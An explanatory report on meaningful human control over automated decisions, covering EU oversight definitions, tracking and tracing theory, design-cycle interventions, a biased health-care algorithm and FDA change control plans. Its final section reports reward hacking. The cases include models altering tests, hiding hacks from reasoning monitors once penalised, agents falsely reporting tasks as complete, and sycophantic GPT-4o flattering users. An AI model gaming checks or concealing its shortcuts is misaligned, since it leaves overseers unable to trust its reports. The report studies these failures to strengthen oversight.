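# Meaningful human control over automated decisions: intervening in design and monitoring operation

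## What the design-cycle standard says and where it comes from

Meaningful human control over automated decisions is control that makes the outcome responsive to human reasons and ensures that someone can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and people now apply it to cars, medical diagnosis, content moderation and other fields where software makes decisions. Many systems make decisions too quickly or too often for a person to approve each one. In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission described an alternative, which this report calls the design-cycle standard: people should be able to intervene during the system's design and should monitor its operation.

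Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide 10,000 claims a month. The model gets 10 of them wrong, rejecting some people who qualify and approving some who do not, and nobody knows in advance which 10. If officials spent five minutes checking each claim, they would need about 833 hours a month, the working time of five or six people, and 999 of every 1,000 checks would confirm the model's decision. The agency would like to stop approving claims one by one and still be able to say that people control the outcome.

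### The 2019 text

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, recounts the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 52 experts published a first version in December 2018, more than 500 commenters replied, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019. The Commission backed the guidelines the same day in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2019, COM(2019) 168). Footnote 13 of that paper restates the group's three modes of human oversight.

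| Mode | What people do, according to footnote 13 | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervene in every decision cycle (one pass of the system from input to decision) | An official looks at each of the 10,000 claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | Have the capability to intervene during the design cycle; monitor operation | Staff can shape the data, rules and tests, and someone watches the decisions come out |
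| Human-in-command | Oversee the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it | The director decides whether the model may handle disability claims at all |

The Guidelines themselves, as reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, define human-in-the-loop slightly differently, as the *capability* for intervention in every cycle. Under that wording, a person must be able to intervene in every cycle but need not do so. Both versions add that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For the benefits agency it is possible, but it would take 833 hours. Whether it is desirable depends on how many of the ten errors the officials would catch.

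The Commission describes human-on-the-loop in one sentence, which asks that people have the "capability" to intervene in the design cycle and that they monitor the system once it is running. It does not define "design cycle". If an agency buys its model from a vendor, it is unclear whether the cycle includes the vendor's choice of training data or only the agency's own settings, and whether it includes a change of threshold six months after launch. A workable reading takes the design cycle as the repeated sequence of choosing a purpose, data, objective, tests, release conditions and updates. "Capability" is loose too, because an agency has it if its staff could have changed the training data, even if they never looked at the data.

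The larger omission is in the monitoring half of the sentence, which gives the person who monitors no power to stop anything. The ability to override a decision appears only under human-in-command, as one of several things that mode "can include". Read strictly, the on-the-loop wording would allow the agency to have an official watch a screen with no way to hold a payment. The European Commission does offer the modes as examples of governance mechanisms, which an organisation may combine, and in the same paper it asks for a fall-back plan in case of problems. But a fall-back plan need not give the monitor any authority.

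The paper pairs the modes with a rule that "the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system", the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. In the December 2018 draft by the expert group, known as the AI HLEG, the section on oversight has no loop labels and ties the extra testing to the system's degree of *autonomy* instead. If two agencies run the same model with the same autonomy, but one has a monitor who can hold payments and the other has a monitor who can only watch, the draft requires the same amount of testing from both. The final text requires more from the agency whose monitor can only watch, but doesn't specify how much more.

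The Guidelines are non-binding, and the European Commission described them as creating no new legal obligations. After a trial with more than 350 stakeholders, the experts revised the accompanying checklist into the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Binding oversight duties for high-risk systems came only with the EU AI Act.

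### Live supervision, the older meaning

Engineers had used the loop terms for decades before the EU group adopted them. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "human in the loop" to control engineering in the 1950s. The loop was the control circuit of a system such as missile fire control, and the human was an awkwardly variable component that designers hoped to simplify or replace. The earliest published use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000 and concerns touch devices for exploring objects in a virtual museum. By 2011 the phrase described a person monitoring the planning of military drone missions, and by 2012 it described people who actively guided automated planners for unmanned vehicles. In their survey of meanings, the design cycle first appears with the EU definition.

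The term "human on the loop" has never been used consistently, but it mostly refers to live supervision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the classical case as a human who watches a dashboard and can intervene immediately. They distinguish the modes by the human's causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before any decision is made, while a human on the loop supervises a system that runs without her but whose output she can prevent, change or override. An official who can watch but not affect the outcome is therefore not on the loop in this sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the on-the-loop human as monitoring and intervening on exceptions. An auditor who learned the term from weapons or aviation would therefore expect the benefits agency to have a stop button, although the EU definition does not mention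 one.

Baum and Laux also offer a way to connect the two meanings, based on when the correction happens. Oversight is synchronous if the agency's official can hold a refusal before it takes effect. It is asynchronous if she reads last month's log and has the model retrained, which is too late for last month's claimants. It is anticipatory if she sets a limit beforehand, such as a rule that the model may never refuse a claim because a document is missing. For anticipatory oversight, they require that people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limit, a condition that bears directly on the EU text. They count a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as plain design, so the design half of the standard amounts to oversight only where people can revisit design choices during that time.

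### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control has a separate origin. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was central to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, although states and scholars still have not agreed on a definition. The demand for meaningful human control combined three objections that critics had raised to such weapons: that a machine could not tell combatants from civilians, that a machine should never decide over life and death, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime.

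Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the demand for such control into a theory. They start from the observation that a person can be in the loop and still control very little, for example when pressing a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an ordinary action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They then extend that process to include machines, which yields two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

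The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. A model can give mostly right answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background snow. The benefits model might likewise have learned to refuse claims that arrive on paper, because most paper claims in the old files failed. It could be right 9,990 times in 10,000 and still not track entitlement, and it would keep refusing paper claims even if the legislature widened the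 benefit.

The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. The standard example is a drunk driver who is incapable at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. If the agency's data scientists know the model does badly on irregular incomes but assume the caseworkers will deal with it, while the head of benefits accepts responsibility for every decision but believes the model is close to perfect, nobody at the agency meets the condition, because no one person understands both the model's weaknesses and their own accountability for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders, and note that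 it can arise without anyone intending misuse.

Both conditions shift control towards design. Whether a model tracks entitlement or paperwork depends on its data and objective, which people choose before the first claim arrives. Control in this sense does not require a person to be close to the decision in space or time, and the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators as well as operators. Design also includes more than the software. A carmaker's vehicle that cannot cope with cyclists may stay under control if road planners give it a separate lane, and drivers may need new training and licensing before anyone can reasonably expect them to do their part. Similarly, the agency could use a claim form that sends claims with irregular incomes to a caseworker, and train the head of benefits to recognise where the model fails.

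Some participants in the weapons debate, including Peter Asaro, rejected this and insisted that a human must decide on each individual attack close to the time it occurs. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding of the machine. They seem right to focus on understanding, because requiring a human to approve each attack does not ensure that the person understands the basis for the decision. An official who clicks through 10,000 claims can likewise approve each one without that understanding.

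The theory has two limits that matter for the agency. First, it treats control as necessary but not sufficient for good outcomes, so an agency that built its model to save money by refusing deserving claimants could still have excellent control. Second, it gives engineers little to work with. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that the concept is ill-defined and ignores operational context, and they respond with four properties that a team can design for. The system needs an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which it may operate. The people and the software need compatible representations of the situation. The software's actions need explicit links to people who know they are responsible. And a person's responsibility must match their ability and authority to control the system, which is clearly not the case for a monitor who has no stop button.

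### The dispute over AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps, make both conditions harder to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approving each action "impossible by construction". Live monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think people can still secure tracking if they do the work earlier. They distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, from distal reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind a whole stretch of activity. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good local reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask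 at short notice. The leader would reject this pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal. They propose a written "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and when it must hand a matter back to a person. The leader writes the agenda beforehand, inspects what the agent did, and revises it. This process is close to the design half of the EU standard, except that it is repeated.

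It is unclear whether agents will stick to such an agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a live test that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting tasks as complete when they were not. They argue that people should defer deployment unless they can express the agenda as reasons, inspect the agent's conduct against it and change it in time. Liu and Xu are stricter. They would give AI full autonomy only over routine, low-risk tasks and leave the final decision to humans wherever the risk is high, regardless of any limits set in advance.

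Tracing is also difficult. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records cannot be used to assess liability unless they show who controlled a given part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. Baum and colleagues reply, in effect, that the person who sets the agenda must answer for it regardless of fault, since she had the chance to take precautions. That settles who owes the explanation, but a manager who misjudges her agent's capabilities can be fully answerable and still lack the understanding of them that tracing requires.

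### What a monitor needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a single overseer needs in order to reduce risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. At the agency, that could be a button that holds a payment or a refusal. An observer lacks this power, and so does anyone whose options only look real, such as an official with a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The official must be able to tell that a refusal is wrong and know what would put it right. Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. This is difficult when 9,990 decisions in 10,000 are fine. Fitting intentions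 means that she wants to reduce the risk. An official whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may not want to. Designers have the least influence over this last condition, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

All four come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, because causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An official who can watch the ten wrong decisions go out but can do nothing about them is therefore neither effective nor responsible for them. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice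 felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one.

The EU wording seems weak against these conditions. Monitoring provides some epistemic access but doesn't guarantee any of the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues place "monitoring system performance" and "making engineering decisions" outside human oversight proper, as extra duties an overseer might also have. These two activities are nearly the same as the two halves of the EU definition. If the benefits agency wants its monitor to be an overseer, someone has to decide during the design cycle to give her a working hold button, enough information to know when to press it, and the authority to do so.

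## Where people can intervene in the design cycle

The hold button is one of many design choices that people make before a system's first decision. At the benefits agency, someone also has to choose what the model predicts, which old files to train it on and what confidence level to require before the system refuses a claim. Each choice affects all 10,000 monthly claims, so changing one can correct errors that a caseworker reading a single file would never notice. The agency also needs records showing that people actually used their ability to intervene.

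### The decisions in order

At the agency, the levers might fall to these people:

| Decision | Who could intervene | Lever | Record that they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Director | Refuse the project, or confine it to some claims | Decision paper comparing the model with caseworkers |
| What the model predicts | Head of benefits, data scientists | Choose another target | Note of the targets they considered and why they chose one |
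| Data and labels | Data scientists, experienced caseworkers | Add, remove or relabel old files | Log of changes to the data |
| Training objective | Data scientists | Give some errors or groups more weight | Settings they tried, with results |
| Decision threshold | Head of benefits | Move the cut-off | Signed value, with the errors she expected |
| Testing | Testers outside the development team | Fail the model | Pass marks dated before the test, and results |
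| Release | One senior official | Withhold the release, or start with one office | Signed note listing known weaknesses |
| Limits on use | Head of benefits | Block some claims from the model | List of blocked claims, and exceptions |
| Updates and withdrawal | The official who signed the release | Reject an update, restore an old version, switch off | Version history with reasons |

Deciding whether to automate requires knowing how often caseworkers get claims wrong today, which is easy to overlook. A system that makes ten errors in 10,000 claims would be a large improvement if officials make 300, but worse if they make five. Some problems are a poor fit for any model, and a 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives two warning signs. One is that a characteristic such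 as ethnic origin influences nearly all the information the model would use. The other is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

If the project goes ahead, the data scientists need a target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The agency wants to know who is entitled to the benefit, but no database records that, so the data scientists must choose a substitute. They could use the caseworkers' past decisions, which contain the caseworkers' mistakes. They could correct those decisions with the results of appeals, but a claimant who gave up after a wrongful refusal would still be recorded as correctly refused. Or they could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a few hundred old claims afresh without seeing the original outcome. That is slow, but it also shows how far the original decisions differ from actual entitlement.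 *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) tells developers to presume that data is biased or incomplete until they can demonstrate otherwise, and to document any correction.

The training objective is the formula that scores the model's mistakes while it learns. The simplest version counts every mistake equally. Suppose 200 of the monthly claims come from people with irregular incomes, and all ten errors occur in those claims. Their error rate is 5%, fifty times the average, but training that minimises the average error rate does little to correct this. Data scientists can give those claims more weight, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate on other claims, and changes to training sometimes have unintended side effects.

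The threshold is easier for a non-specialist to control. Suppose the model gives each claim a probability *p* that the claimant qualifies, a wrongful refusal does harm *R*, and a wrongful payment does harm *A*. The expected harm is *p* × *R* if the agency refuses the claim and (1 − *p*) × *A* if it pays. The agency therefore does least expected harm if it pays whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If officials think a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold should be 0.25. An agency that leaves it at 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, possibly without anyone noticing that this was a choice. The head of benefits can choose the threshold without understanding how the model works, provided that the probabilities match real frequencies and someone tells her how many errors of each kind to expect.

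Testers need claims that the model has not seen, including enough from the groups where it might fail. Dainow and Brey recommend also testing whether the people who use the system or are affected by its decisions understand its purpose and limits. They want developers to treat a missed ethical requirement as seriously as a software bug, so a model that reaches its accuracy target but fails an ethical requirement is unfinished.

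At release, the agency should give the model's test results and known weaknesses to one official, who signs knowing that she will answer for the consequences. This brings the agency much closer to meeting the tracing condition. She can also set limits, such as keeping disability claims away from the model, and a claim form that enforces the limit is more reliable than a memo that everyone has to read.

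Updates reopen all of these choices. Dainow and Brey ask developers to keep it possible, where they can, to return to each earlier state of the system and work out what it would have decided then. The agency would need this to reconsider last March's refusals after finding a fault in June. Withdrawing the model also requires people who can take the work back. If the director switches it off after the agency has let its caseworkers go, 10,000 claimants a month will be left without a decision.

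An agency that buys its model may be able to intervene only in the later stages of design, because the vendor has already chosen the target, data and objective. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes how the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which legislators later amended, divided responsibility in such cases. Most duties fell on the provider, usually the firm that put the system on the market. A user who changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it would take on the provider's duties. For systems that needed outside assessment, the assessors could get the training and test data and, on a reasoned request, the source code. An agency could ask for similar access in its contract. Without that access, its staff would have little basis for questioning the target.

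### A wrong target that case review did not fix

The best-known example of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm using its inputs, objective and scores together with data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

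The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at the median score $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

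To measure how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected ranking. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The correction also raised it at every other threshold above the median, so the hospital could not have solved the problem by moving its cut-off.

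Doctors at the hospital also reviewed background information on patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether each would benefit from the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random at the same rates. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test (P = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

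Even so, case review would struggle here, because a doctor considers one patient at a time and each score was a reasonable forecast of that patient's costs. Sick patients below the 55th percentile never came up for review. The bias became visible only when someone compared thousands of scores with a separate measure of health. Better information would have helped the reviewers. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the enrolled group would have been 26.9% Black, but someone would first have had to build a model that predicted health.

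The researchers did build one. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. These are the results for the top 3% of scores under each model:

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
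| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the model that predicted illness found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital whose main aim is to save money might still choose the cost target. That is a policy decision about what the programme is for, and it seems wrong to leave it to whoever finds cost data most convenient.

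Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

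The study is strong evidence that a design change can remove most of a bias of this kind, but the 84% reduction comes from an experiment on the manufacturer's dataset. In October 2019 the researchers were still working with the company, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version. In February 2020 Kusner and Loftus still described the algorithm as using costs to stand in for health needs. Neither publication shows that the company adopted the new target in the version hospitals use, or that the new target changed which patients received help.

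The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it trained its model to predict refusals by caseworkers who had treated paper claims more harshly. An official who checked the model's refusals against the caseworkers' past decisions would find nothing wrong.

### Proposals for designing control in

The four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose would help a team catch such a mistake earlier. Their main example from office work is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers, and a model scores them on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The model was trained on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicant is told how the model computed the scores.

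The first property is an explicit boundary around the situations in which the system may operate. Engineers of automated vehicles already define an "operational design domain", the conditions, such as roads and weather, that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. The designers of the hiring system would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves, which may conflict. Software can enforce some boundaries, much as flight controls block commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe range. Moral boundaries are harder to put into code, so people must keep the authority to decide when to depart from them, and whether to use AI in that setting at all.

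The second property is that the people and the software work with compatible representations of the task. In hiring, everyone involved needs the same idea of competence, but an applicant and an employer can understand "teamwork" differently, and a model trained on past reviews can represent it in yet another way. This is the property the health-care algorithm most plainly lacked, because the programme was for patients with complex health needs but the algorithm represented need as cost.

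The third requires that responsibility not exceed authority, and that authority not exceed ability. A manager who has the final say on hiring but signs whatever list the model produces has authority without much ability to use it. The same would be true of an official at the benefits agency who could reject an update but never saw its test results.

The last property is a two-way link between human decisions and the system's actions. People who make a choice with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it. When something goes wrong, investigators should be able to trace it to the choices that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want teams to log all relevant human decisions about design, use and policy. In the hiring case, investigators should be able to trace a rejected applicant's score to whoever decided that past performance reviews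 were a fair measure of ability. Tracing decisions can be difficult even with good logs when many people and several pieces of software are involved.

They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and treat each as a matter of degree. They do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting, so a team could use the properties to find gaps but not to certify that it has control.

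Dainow and Brey give developers something closer to a work plan. They wrote their guidance for the European Commission's research directorate, building on the 2019 Guidelines. It is meant for projects seeking EU research funding, and following it is optional. They divide development into six phases: objectives, requirements, high-level design, data collection, detailed design, and testing. They propose turning ethical principles into system requirements and then scheduling tasks to meet them, as developers do for speed or security.

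At the benefits agency, the design cycle would begin with a review of the project's purpose, if possible with an ethicist. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the ethical requirements. In the requirements phase, the team would write a plan that names who carries out each ethical task and who checks it. During high-level design, the team would add logs of the model's decisions and a way for people to override them, such as a hold button for the person monitoring the system.

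The guidance is weaker where a requirement is hard to meet. Many tasks apply only "whenever possible" or where relevant, and a project can sometimes proceed even if it is technically unable to meet a requirement. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a system that books appointments needs less explanation than one that approves loans. But it leaves much of the judgement about which requirements matter to the developers. The six phases also stop at testing, and Dainow and Brey treat deployment and use separately.

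### Consultation and the power to stop a design

Affected people and ethics staff have very different powers under this guidance. Dainow and Brey want developers to include a diverse set of stakeholders when they specify objectives and requirements, and to consult them on the ethical issues whenever possible and relevant. During testing, developers should ask the stakeholders whether the system accounts for their values and needs, and make adjustments "where needed", but the developers decide what is needed. A claimants' group that thought the agency should not automate refusals could object at both stages, and the project could still go ahead.

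A footnote in the guidance goes further for ethics staff, requiring an organisation to identify the people responsible for ethical governance and give them "the authority to enforce their decisions". A large organisation could give this role to a department with a representative on the board and compliance officers in the development teams, while a small one could give it to a senior developer part-time. The part-time arrangement seems unlikely to work well, because the developer might have to block a release that her own team has spent a year preparing.

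Kusner and Loftus also want developers to work with the people their algorithms are likely to affect. They point to the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by criminal-justice algorithms to speak at academic conferences, which led to closer collaboration and a joint tutorial on pre-trial detention. They propose a rotating panel of stakeholders to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions, perhaps within an international regulator. The panel could uncover problems, but they do not propose giving it the power to halt a system.

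These recommendations and the one encouraging example do not show how often affected people or ethics staff have changed or stopped a design. In the health-care case, outsiders got a manufacturer to try a new target, but they were researchers who had years of hospital data and depended on the company's cooperation. The patients who had missed out on extra care played no part in the redesign the study describes.

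An agency can tell whether it is consulting people or sharing control with them by looking at what happens when they object. If the claimants' panel opposes the target and the project continues unless the data scientists agree with the panel, the panel is only advising. It would have some control if the agency needed the panel's approval to release the model, or if an objection meant that someone outside the project had to make the decision and answer in writing.

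### Changes after release: the FDA's change control plans

Medical device regulation is a working example of outside control over later changes. Makers of AI software may want to improve their models often, and a full regulatory review each time would be slow. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA reviews both together, and if it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

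The law firm Knobbe Martens lists three parts of a predetermined change control plan. A description of modifications specifies what the manufacturer intends to change and which aspects of performance this will affect. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including acceptance criteria set in advance. An impact assessment covers the effects of the changes. According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which discusses a parallel draft for all devices, the FDA wants a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify rather than a list of every change it might conceivably make.

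A manufacturer needs a new submission if a change is not in its plan or if it cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports two examples from the FDA. Under a plan, a company whose software helps primary care doctors assess skin lesions could extend it to more types of camera, but it would need a new submission to offer the software directly to patients. A model that detects physiological instability could not start predicting it under an existing plan, because the earlier version could not do that.

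The FDA first issued this guidance in final form on 4 December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. It is non-binding, although it rests on a provision of federal law. The wider guidance, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026. An international forum of device regulators has also finalised a document on how agencies may adopt such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Policy on devices that use generative AI is less settled. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices, asking for views on topics including risk assessment and monitoring after release. It had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

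The benefits agency could write a similar plan. It might allow quarterly retraining on recent claims with the same target and inputs, provided that wrongful refusals do not rise overall or among people with irregular incomes. A new target, a new type of benefit or permission for the model to refuse claims without a caseworker would require a fresh decision. The most useful feature of the FDA process is that an outside body can refuse the plan, and the agency would have no such body. A change plan also applies only when someone changes the system. If claimants' working lives change while the model stays the same, its errors may grow without triggering a review.

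### What an organisation would need

Before an organisation could credibly say that people can intervene during its system's design cycle, it would need at least:

- A written account of where its design cycle begins and ends, and a contract that lets it examine and challenge the choices its vendor made.
- A named person for each decision from automation to withdrawal, with the authority to change that decision and the time and information to judge it.
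- A comparison of the model's target with the outcome the organisation actually cares about, broken down by the groups most likely to lose out.
- A threshold that someone responsible for policy chose after seeing how many errors of each kind to expect.
- Tests that the model can fail, with pass marks that the development team cannot lower once the results are in.
- A release signed by one person who knows the system's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its effects.
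- A rule for which later changes need a new review, and who conducts it.
- A way back to an earlier version or to human decisions, which staff have rehearsed.
- A stated power for ethics staff and affected people, such as a right to delay a release until someone outside the project answers their objection.
- Records of the interventions people have made, including those that management turned down. If there are none after several years, the organisation should find out whether anyone has tried.

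## Why design decisions control less than they appear to

An organisation could meet every item on that list and still have a system whose behaviour nobody chose. People who design a trained model choose what it learns from, but that only partly determines what it learns. Their tests find only the faults they thought to look for. Many organisations run a model that somebody else designed. At the companies that build the most advanced models, AI now does much of the design work.

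### Rewards shape behaviour indirectly

In ordinary software, one programmer can write a rule that the benefits agency never refuses a claim because a document is missing, and another can read that rule. Programmers do not write such rules into a trained model. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The designers choose the scoring system, but training makes any behaviour that raises the score more likely, including reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that its program has to pass.

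Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. If developers also lower the score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, training rewards the model both for taking fewer shortcuts and for writing about them less.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned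 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Developers who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This is one small run with one comparison, but the result is what the mechanism predicts.

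Other training choices can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments with openly available models and tools. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that limits how far a model drifts from its earlier version. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This surprised the researchers, and a designer who added the penalty to keep training stable would have had little reason to expect it.

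The agency could run into the same trouble. Suppose its model writes a reason for each refusal, and the data scientists lower the model's score whenever the reason mentions that the claim came on paper. The model might stop mentioning paper but keep refusing paper claims.

Designers can still correct such faults if they measure the outcome separately from what they train on. Google could see that something was wrong because it compared the model's solutions with its reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The researchers in the health-care case likewise knew that their new target reduced the bias because they had separate data on patients' health. So designers can control a trained model, but they do so by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. The agency would need to compare refusal rates for paper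 and online claims from equally entitled people, whatever reasons the model gave.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two unusually detailed accounts of how the change got through review.

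The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

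Before the launch, the update went through these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
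| Expert testing | Hands-on use by experienced model designers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, since the release process did not include one | None |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the test repeated the bias in the training instead of exposing it.

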